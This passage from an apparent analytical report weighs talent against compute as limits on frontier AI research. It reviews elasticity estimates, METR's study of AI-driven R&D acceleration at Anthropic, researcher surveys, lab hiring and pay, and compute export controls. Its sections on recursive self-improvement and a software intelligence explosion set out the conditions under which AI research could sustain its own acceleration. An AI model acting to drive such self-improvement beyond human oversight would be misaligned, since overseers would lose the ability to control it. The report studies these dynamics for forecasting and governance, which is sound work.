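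Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption of the first version, that all compute is equally useful however large models have become. A researcher who wants to know whether an idea will improve a frontier model may have to test it near frontier scale, which takes more compute as models grow. The second version therefore measures experiment compute by the number of near-frontier runs it allows. It gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that research labour and compute are combined in fixed proportions.

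The two versions differ because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. For example, if the price of a unit of compute halves while a frontier model comes to need five times as much compute, one frontier-scale experiment costs 2.5 times as much as before. Over the decade, labs devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If compute was getting cheaper, labs were switching to the cheaper input, as they would if compute and labour were substitutes. If the price of experiments was rising faster than wages, labs were spending more on compute because they could not replace it with labour.

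Random error doesn't explain the gap between the two estimates, because the first stays above 1 and the second stays below it even with the larger of the two margins of error that Whitfill and Wu report. Which estimate is right depends on how labs do research. They note that the first version of the equation has better data, but that adding training compute to it should not have changed the answer if that version were right.

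Whitfill and Wu's data is weak, which is a bigger problem for the second version. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that each lab's research used a third as much compute as its training, a ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate for the same company and year implies that research used far more than training, with about nine dollars going to other research compute for each dollar spent on final training runs, though the two sources may define training differently. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed the same for a decade. If it changed, both estimates could be off, and the second could be "badly wrong", in Whitfill and Wu's words. Assuming a constant ratio also makes the number of frontier experiments per lab constant, so once the equation controls for training compute,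 the only variation left is in headcount. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff.

### Whether progress depends on scale

Which version is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a lab that can predict frontier results from runs a thousandth of the size, so it can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one at full scale. They show that this advantage doesn't change σ if it stays constant. If researchers, human or artificial, kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, their skill would increasingly make up for a shortage of compute.

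Small experiments may not reveal some useful methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of "scale-dependent" changes, whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Suppose a change saves 2 percent of the compute in a small run and half of it in a frontier run. A team with few chips would dismiss the small saving as noise and miss a method worth billions of dollars, which a team with many chips would find. Talent would not help the smaller team much, because the large saving appears only at a scale it can't afford.

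Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress might come from better data rather than new algorithms. Estimates of how fast software improves rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and relaxing some of those assumptions could change the result nearly tenfold. If scale-dependent changes are as important as Epoch AI suspects, some of the progress credited to talent comes from having more chips, and it would slow if the supply of chips slowed.

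### An estimate from payrolls

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) gives labour a much larger weight. It uses the fixed-weight formula, in which an efficient firm's spending on each input, as a share of its output, equals that input's weight. American research and development organisations pay their employees about 80 percent of the value they add, so the paper gives labour a weight of 0.80 and computing equipment 0.20.

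They then compared the formula with long-run records of AI research. Computing power doubled about every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten. The formula fits these records, since computing power grows 32-fold in ten years and 32^0.20 is 2. The match is more persuasive because the weights came from payroll data, not from the records they were supposed to explain.

Papers and patents are a poor guide to frontier models, however. Performance on machine learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers did. Douglas and Verstyuk also assumed that AI's share of all computing stayed constant, though they note that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. Frontier labs also spend differently from ordinary research organisations. Compute accounted for about $8 billion of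 OpenAI's $19 billion in research and development expenses in 2025. The same reasoning would give compute a weight of about 0.42 there, close to Greenblatt's 0.45.

The weights determine how far talent can compensate for a shortage of chips. A lab with a tenth of its rival's experiment compute would need 1.8 times the rival's research labour to keep up under Douglas and Verstyuk's weights, and 6.6 times under Greenblatt's. Under fixed proportions, no amount of labour would be enough. A lab could conceivably hire 1.8 times as many good researchers as its rival, but it could not hire 6.6 times as many if the rival were richer and competing for the same people.

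### Models of research that improves itself

The formulas matter more when AI systems supply the labour, because research then increases one of its own inputs. Whitfill and Wu show that a software intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement on a fixed stock of chips that Davidson's essay considers, is possible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually limits progress however many AI researchers there are, unless each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that exception unlikely, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

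Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, trace the feedback step by step. Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors. Better algorithms make a more capable model, and a more capable model helps to find better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1 percent, and the strength of the loop is the product of its links. Progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips if

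direct effect of past discoveries + (algorithms → capability) × (capability → new discoveries) > 1

Suppose 1 percent better algorithms directly raise the rate of discovery by 0.6 percent, because new ideas get harder to find. Suppose they also raise capability by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.6 percent. The total effect is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is below 1, so progress slows down. If the effect of capability on discovery rose from 0.6 to 1, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up. A shortage of experiment compute, chips to run AI researchers, data or human judgement would weaken one of these effects.

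Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI progress, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, raises research productivity. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimated that the increase since coding agents arrived was roughly 9 percent a point, and rising. At 14 points a year, that multiplies research productivity by about 3.3 in a year, compared with about 7 at the 15 percent threshold. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own speed-up, and the paper appeared in September 2026, before METR published its findings from Anthropic.

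*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of research each chip delivers on those tasks, which the other models combine. An ordinary production function implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, finds that implausible and assumes that tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest. Under that assumption, an intelligence explosion needs both the share of tasks and the output per chip to grow fast enough.

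Past trends suggest that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces about 1.07 doublings of output per chip, barely enough to sustain the next doubling. For the range of tasks, the figure was 3.45 doublings. When Tadepalli varied the uncertain numbers at random, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the trials. The share was zero in the fifth of trials where output per chip grew most slowly and 85 percent in the fifth where it grew fastest. Estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it can't show whether a lack of experiments would stop the process.

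### METR's study inside Anthropic

All these estimates come from outside the labs. The closest look from inside is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, including figures for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

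METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the same data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

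Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw two possible reasons. The data may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no other change in pace, but that the unreleased internal models are hard to reconcile with that reading.

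*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. It found no clear bottleneck over the next year.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redactions, so outsiders cannot check the part of the study that bears most directly on which resource is scarce. METR could disclose which of its conclusions depended on redacted material, which helps, but the 80 percent figure is still a guess based on undisclosed evidence.

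Anthropic's figures have moved in the same direction. The public version of its August report said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

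### How much faster the researchers must be

If experiments also need compute, doubling progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Under Greenblatt's weights, a lab with the same chips needs 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times the labour. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa likewise guessed that overall research would double once researchers were around 3.5 times as productive as before.

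Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the Anthropic study, arrives at a higher figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. The requirement keeps rising because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10. Staff at Anthropic informally report about 12.

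Self-reported productivity is weak evidence, and the closest measurements also have limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 300 million pieces of work at 718 firms and found that coding agents made programmers more productive but did not increase the output of finished software by as much. People still had to review the code, reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision, so there was a shortage of skilled attention that more chips don't relieve.

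A small experiment measures the gain more cleanly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Under Greenblatt's weights, labour that is 1.8 times as productive raises progress by about 38 percent if compute stays the same. But the task had a clear score and the older model already helped, so the experiment doesn't show how much either model adds to the slower work of deciding what to study.

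Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a larger claim, that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having every technical employee work four hours without them for each real hour. Earlier in the year, Greenblatt thought a gain of that size very unlikely and, according to Mowshowitz, expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's result is well above that, so either the labour gain was larger than Greenblatt believed or something else was speeding Anthropic up.

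### Tadepalli's reply

The other possible cause is experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, considers a lab whose researchers can test four times as many ideas because of AI. If the lab keeps the same number of chips, most of the ideas wait and progress rises 2.1-fold. If it also quadruples its experiment compute, progress rises fourfold and each chip is worth as much as before. At a steady price per chip, the lab should therefore expand compute in proportion to the gain in labour.

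In that case labour and compute share the credit in the ratio of their weights, 55 to 45. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the resulting division of METR's 80 percent:

| Cause | Share of the acceleration |
|---|---|
| AI assistance | 44% |
| More experiment compute | 36% |
| Unexplained | 20% |

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli argues that experiment compute could still be the cause. The finding of no bottleneck is also inconclusive, since a lab that buys more chips whenever its researchers run short won't observe one. One Anthropic researcher described themselves to METR as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on code.

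The argument depends on the price of compute. Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter, and chips it moves into research can't serve customers. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the lab adds less compute and AI deserves more of the credit. According to Barlark, AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. If labour and compute are complements, the share would stay below 75 percent even if the cost rose fourfold. METR's figure would also fit a lab that adjusts its compute slowly, but the lab would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, and Tadepalli doubts that a frontier lab neglects its compute budget that much.

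Tadepalli also infers the extra compute from what a rational lab would do, rather than measuring it. The explanation holds only if experiment compute grew faster than its earlier trend after October 2025. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown roughly fourfold a year since 2023, but that steady growth was already contributing to the old pace, so it can't explain a new one. The total also doesn't show whether growth in experiment compute sped up, though Anthropic has records that would.

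METR's and Tadepalli's views may be closer than their percentages. If the extra chips became worth buying only because AI had produced more ideas to test, METR can reasonably credit AI with the chips' effect. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to slow research down. On METR's accounting, the acceleration comes from models that a lab already has, while on Tadepalli's, limiting experiment compute would also limit the acceleration.

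### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind has as much compute as any lab, and in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. By then AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

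Google's result is consistent with writing code not having been the main limit on its research. It also supports Anthropic's warning about the gap between lines of code and progress. However, the two labs used different indexes, and METR's own estimate for all developers, 1.4, lies between Google's result and the figure for Anthropic.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), published by The News International at the end of November, reports a later and different account from an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind. He called recursive self-improvement, AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The change may reflect newer models, since six weeks is a long time at the present pace, or the difference between a measurement and an executive's description of a product. The October figures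 are the better evidence about the period they cover, and there is no comparable measurement for November.

### When compute can buy researchers

If AI systems can do research, talent becomes something a lab can obtain by running more chips. Whitfill and Wu write it as

research labour = people + (compute for running AI × efficiency) ÷ compute per AI researcher

Suppose two labs each employ 1,000 researchers, but the first has ten times the second's compute. If people do all the research, the first lab progresses 10^0.45, or 2.8, times as fast under Greenblatt's weights. Now suppose the first lab's chips can also run the equivalent of 10,000 AI researchers, and the second's can run 1,000. The first lab then has 11,000 human and AI researchers to the second's 2,000, and it progresses about 7 times as fast. As AI labour grows to far exceed human labour, the ratio of their speeds approaches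 ten, the ratio of their compute.

Under these formulas, automated research therefore makes a compute advantage matter more. It also means a poorer lab can no longer make up for having less compute by hiring better people, which was its best remedy. The arithmetic probably overstates the effect, because many researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and a lab has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and testing what they propose. If research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, testing would soon take most of the chips. In July, AI-driven research used only about 12 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute.

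People would remain somewhat important as long as AI can't do every part of the work. In Tadepalli's model of research tasks, the parts that need people set a ceiling on output, however many chips run the rest. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, which gives the following ceilings.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Highest possible output, compared with people working alone |
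|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 5.9 times |
| 80% | 62 times |

Doubling the number of equally good people doubles each ceiling. A lab that has automated half of its research therefore still gains proportionally as much from adding skilled people as it did before. Each of them is also worth more, because more work depends on the tasks that only they can do. This changes only when AI can do nearly everything, including choosing which ideas are worth testing.

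*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a software explosion could concentrate economic and military power in a few companies or countries, and that experts disagree sharply about whether one is likely. Labs could narrow the disagreement by randomly assigning different amounts of compute to similar research teams and comparing what they discover. If teams with a tenth of the chips found nearly as much, that would be the first direct evidence that research labour can readily substitute for compute. If they found a tenth as much, adding AI researchers would not weaken the chip owners' control over research.

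## What researchers say and what labs pay for talent

Until a lab runs such an experiment, the most direct evidence about talent comes from researchers' accounts of what slows their work and from what labs pay to hire them.

### A survey from before ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI researchers in the United States what limited their work. Supporters of a National AI Research Resource wanted to spend $2.25 billion largely because they believed researchers lacked compute, but no study had asked the researchers themselves. CSET published the answers in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the details.

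The team listed 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 3,894 people in technical AI jobs, found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete survey responses and 123 partial ones, from less than 2 percent of the people listed. About two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked in universities and 29 percent in industry.

Respondents rated how important different resources were to the success of the project they thought had contributed most to their field in the past five years. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. These ratings show which resources researchers consider indispensable, but not necessarily which one limits their work. What they would buy first if their budget doubled better indicates that limit.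 Fifty-two percent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

Researchers also reported turning down or abandoning projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Forty-three percent had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years, but 76 percent had at least sometimes revised one for that reason, so a shortage of compute changed projects more often than it stopped them.

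The answers were different when the survey asked how much five factors had driven progress across the whole field of AI over the past decade and would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Strongly agree it drove the past decade | Strongly agree it will drive the next |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
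| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

The same people who put talent first in their own projects gave little credit to growth in the number of researchers. They may have meant that skill matters more than headcount, and they may also have wanted more help with their own work. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, CSET warned that researchers might overrate their own importance.

Hardly any of this describes a frontier lab. Industry researchers spent more on compute than academics did but reported using chips for about as many hours, which would be very unlikely if many of them had been training the largest models. The survey's top category for a respondent's most demanding project began at 500,000 chip-hours, which OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply in about 17 minutes. The survey's heaviest users were the most worried about compute and more often wanted to spend extra money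 on it. They were the exception in 2022, but they were also the respondents most like today's frontier labs.

Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that compute was holding back progress on large general models, but thought this affected only a small minority of researchers. Musser, the report's lead author, called such models "important but anomalous" in an article for The Hill. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the survey closed, and these models became the centre of the industry. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measures, the largest training runs of mid-2026 used about 600 times as much compute as those of mid-2022.

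The survey still fairly describes AI research outside the frontier labs in 2022, when people could choose projects to suit their equipment. One respondent, who kept to areas that didn't need more compute, wrote that "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas". The forecast that algorithms would overtake compute has proved partly right. Reasoning methods were a large algorithmic advance, but the labs that adopted them also bought far more chips.

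### Interviews with frontier researchers

Frontier researchers are better represented in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published by Field, Douglas and Krueger in March 2026. The three invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, five of them doctoral students, and the others came from industry and nonprofits.

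The interviewers asked what could stop AI systems from taking over AI research. Limits of some kind came up in 16 of the interviews, with compute mentioned in 11 and data in 5. One researcher at a frontier company called human time a very important constraint on progress at present, but expected it to "drop out" once models could judge their own answers reliably. The study doesn't include a count of how many others would have agreed.

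The ranking is the reverse of CSET's, but this doesn't show that opinion changed. CSET's respondents described their own recent projects, while the interviewees predicted what might obstruct a technology that didn't exist yet. The interviews were also loosely structured, so a researcher who never mentioned data may not have thought of it. Field chose participants partly through personal recommendations and categorized the answers about constraints without anyone else checking the categories.

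More of the participants agreed about which skills would stay scarce. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad, since models can already produce many ideas. A doctoral student added that most ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out those few. If they are right, AI will first replace the labour that labs can hire most easily, and the people with the best judgement will stay scarce for longer.

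Participants also expected AI research systems to change the value of chips. In ten interviews, they described a choice between using limited compute to serve customers and to speed up the company's own research. One guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research models for themselves.

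### Why researchers may misjudge a lab's limits

A researcher who waits days for chips has good reason to call compute the bottleneck, but the wait depends on how the lab divides its chips as well as how many it has. The same researcher might not have to wait if managers moved capacity from customers or another team.

Researchers also don't pay for the compute they use. At $1.95 an hour each, the price Epoch AI used for late 2024, 1,000 more H100s for a year would cost about $17 million, enough to pay about 49 junior researchers $350,000 each. Asking for the chips makes sense for a researcher if they help at all, but buying them makes sense for the lab only if they help more than the 49 people would. A researcher can therefore be right that a project needs more compute even when the lab would gain more from hiring.

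Other biases push survey answers towards talent. Researchers know how much their own skill contributes. People who found compute too scarce may have left the topic before any survey reached them, and those who remain in a field that needs few chips will truthfully say that chips aren't the problem. The managers who set budgets are best placed to compare all three resources, but they have to consider investors, competitors and governments when they speak in public.

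### What Meta's money bought

Labs' spending is better evidence of how much talent matters than what researchers say, and the most extravagant example came from Meta in 2025. After its Llama 4 models disappointed that April, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, largely to hire its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who took charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. The investment was almost as much as OpenAI spent on compute that year, though it also gave Meta 49 percent of Scale.

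Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher $250 million, including $100 million in the first year, according to a New York Times report cited by the newsletter Understanding AI. Offers to other engineers were in the tens of millions. The largest known offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. It could have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and strong share prices, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) ("Star AI researcher once offered $1.5 billion by Zuckerberg announces he is leaving Meta"), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Tulloch turned it down, then joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms.

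The first model from the new team, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Fortune (2026) described it as competitive with the leading models on many tasks in Meta's own tests, but not ahead on every task. In June Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called it Meta's "most credible AI model yet". But the research firm SemiAnalysis suggested that Muse Spark might even be a step backwards from Meta's Llama 3 models, and saw the frontier as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic.

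Muse Spark's score on Epoch AI's index shows that Meta had recovered from Llama 4 within a year but had not taken the lead. It is hard to say how much of the recovery came from the new staff, because Meta changed its compute and data at the same time. A separate Fortune (2026) article from July reports that Zuckerberg had also created a unit in March that moved engineers onto data collection, work that some of them found mind-numbing. At most, Meta's case supports the claim that hiring can help a company use chips it already has or can afford.

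Meta also could not be sure of keeping the people it had hired. Tulloch announced his departure on 9 September 2026, the day after Meta launched its Muse assistant. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had put off leaving until the launch.

### High pay and plentiful chips

A lab with many chips would pay more for the same person even if talent had not become any rarer, so a $250 million offer does not prove that talent is scarcer than compute.

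An equally talented researcher can add more value at a lab that spends more on compute. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research and development compute in 2025, so a way to get 1 percent more out of every experiment would be worth about $80 million a year there. At Z.ai, which spent $216 million on such compute by Epoch AI's estimate, the same idea would be worth about $2 million.

The fixed-weight formula for research gives a similar result. With Greenblatt's weights, the extra progress from one more researcher is

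0.55 × (compute ÷ labour)^0.45

A lab with ten times as much compute per researcher therefore gets about 2.8 times as much from each new hire (10^0.45 ≈ 2.8), so it can outbid the other lab and still profit from the hire.

Junior pay differs by roughly that much. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic. At DeepSeek they earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, paid 14 times a year, or between $100,000 and $200,000 annually. Adjusted for lower prices in China, the American salaries are still about twice as high. The match with the formula is probably a coincidence, because the gap in chips per researcher between OpenAI and DeepSeek may be much more than tenfold, and pay also depends on how much money each lab can raise and what other local employers offer.

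In an essay on talent, Sequoia Capital says that pay has soared because compute is now more abundant. That reasonably explains why each hire became more valuable, but compute still matters. If labs had more chips than their researchers could use, chips would be getting cheaper, but rental prices rose in early 2026. Labs were bidding up the price of both researchers and chips, as one would expect when they badly want faster progress and need both to get it.

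Pay also reflects competition between employers. Sequoia Capital compares star researchers with athletes but says that, unlike many athletes, they have short contracts, so a rival can approach them at any time. An employer may pay both for a researcher's work and to keep them away from a competitor. The Decoder reported that Meta had offered up to $300 million over four years, and that OpenAI's head of human resources called Meta's recruiting "desperate" and "unethical".

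The reported $100 million for one researcher's first year is about 290 times a junior scientist's salary. This gap suggests that labs think a few researchers are extremely hard to replace, because a general shortage of trained researchers would have pushed up junior salaries much further.

### Where the best-known researchers go

Staff move quickly among the leading labs, at least at senior levels. Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in early 2026, and joined Meta in August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Barret Zoph, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, left OpenAI for Google, also in August. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found a start-up.

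Google also lost two of its most famous researchers within a week in June, according to Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026). Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the Transformer and co-led work on Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. According to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) ("Two legends lost in three days"), Google had paid about $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back from his own start-up, and he stayed for less than two years.

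钛媒体 concludes that the best researchers are gathering at OpenAI and Anthropic, with Google as the main source. A few famous departures can't establish a trend, because nobody reports on the researchers who stay. But they are evidence against the idea that talent simply follows compute. Google DeepMind had about as many chips as any lab, and Google was clearly willing to pay, but it still lost Shazeer.

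### DeepSeek's staff

The fullest count of where one frontier developer's researchers trained covers DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers named on the company's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, a database of research publications, and found affiliations for 201 of the researchers.

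| Career history of DeepSeek's authors | Number | Share of 201 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one Chinese institution | 197 | 98% |
| Only Chinese institutions | 111 | 55% |
| Any American institution | 49 | 24% |
| At an American institution in 2025 | 15 | 7% |

Of the 49 with American experience, 31 had spent just one year in the United States. Nine had spent at least five years there, and only three of those nine still had an American affiliation. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train world-class researchers at home and that American universities prepare many others who take their skills back to China.

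A June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two DeepSeek papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. Among the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5 percent had worked and trained only in China, a slightly smaller share than a year earlier. About 70 percent of those who had moved between countries ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay there. The 31 people who had worked on all of the first five papers also worked on both new ones, so DeepSeek kept its core team while American labs were losing theirs.

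These figures are informative about DeepSeek but much less so about Chinese researchers in general, because a study that begins with DeepSeek's authors can't show how many others stayed in America. If 100 Chinese researchers went to the United States, 90 stayed, and a Chinese company hired from the 10 who returned, a study of that company would find that nearly all its American-trained staff had gone home. The DeepSeek figures are therefore compatible with Epoch AI's finding that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers at American institutions stay in the country.

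The database may also have confused some researchers who share a name. It lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the current American affiliations of DeepSeek's authors, and both are unlikely employers for people building a language model. If these are errors, fewer of the authors have American experience, and the case that China trains its own researchers is stronger.

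Zegart and Johnston reject the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced staff. They compare DeepSeek's authors with the 265 named on OpenAI's o1 release. The median DeepSeek author had an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each, against 6 at OpenAI. But the median DeepSeek author had fewer total citations, 249 against 338, and OpenAI's average citation count was about four times DeepSeek's because of a few very prominent people. By these measures, typical researchers at the two labs had similar records, but OpenAI had more highly cited researchers. Publications are a poor measure of skill, though, at companies that keep much of their work secret.

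Zegart and Johnston present this as a warning that talent matters as well as hardware, but it can equally support the case for compute. If DeepSeek's ordinary researchers are about as accomplished as OpenAI's and DeepSeek still trails by months, its shortage of chips becomes a likelier explanation for the gap, unless the few star researchers account for it.

### A person's time and a person's knowledge

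Talent is partly rival, like chips, and partly nonrival, like data. A researcher's working time is rival because an hour spent at OpenAI is lost to Google, but the researcher's knowledge is nonrival. Google's remaining staff still know whatever they learned from Shazeer, and he can use the same knowledge at OpenAI.

Suppose two labs each have a useful training method that the other lacks. If a leading researcher moves from the first lab to the second, the first loses that person's labour but keeps its method, and the second gains both. Confidentiality rules may limit what the researcher can share, but the researcher keeps a good sense of which experiments are worth running.

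In three of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers doubted that labs could keep an advantage secret for long, partly because employees change jobs. Job changes may partly explain why rivals matched OpenAI's reasoning models so quickly.

Epoch AI cautions that job changes do not necessarily favour poorer labs. People move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but they also move from universities and smaller labs to the companies with the most chips. Someone who knows a valuable method can usually earn more at a company with more compute to apply it to. Job changes may therefore spread methods widely while concentrating the people who invent them at a few labs.

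Scarce talent also gives researchers themselves some power. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who have challenged executives at OpenAI and other labs, and whose approval any deal with the Trump administration or between companies would effectively need. A company can secure its data and chips, but its researchers can resign, as one at Anthropic did in September over fears that the labs were racing towards a technology they might not control. One resignation does a large lab little harm if the remaining staff already know what that person knew. To slow the lab down, many of the people who are hardest to replace would have to leave together and not join its competitors.

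## Controls on compute and their record so far

Compute governance means using control over chips to influence who develops advanced AI, and how. It builds on the fact that chips stay in the data centre where their owner installed them, while researchers can take what they know to another lab. The United States has practised one form of it since 2022 by restricting chip exports to China, and several governments have written rules for models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

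### Four properties that make a resource governable

Sastry and colleagues made the most detailed case for controls on compute in 2024. They judge a resource by four properties and rate compute high on all of them.

| Property | Meaning | Why compute has it |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Outsiders can find out who has the resource | A large cluster fills a building the size of several football fields and draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes |
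| Excludability | Someone can stop others from using it | Whoever holds the chips can disconnect a user |
| Quantifiability | Someone can measure how much of it there is | Inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed and memory |
| Supply chain concentration | A few firms make it, and nobody can quickly replace them | TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML sells |

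These properties let a government require reports on large computing clusters, steer chips towards some projects and away from others, and cut off a developer that breaks the rules. A satellite image can show a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or recommending films. A regulator needs the operator to report how the chips are used, which raises privacy problems for the operator's customers.

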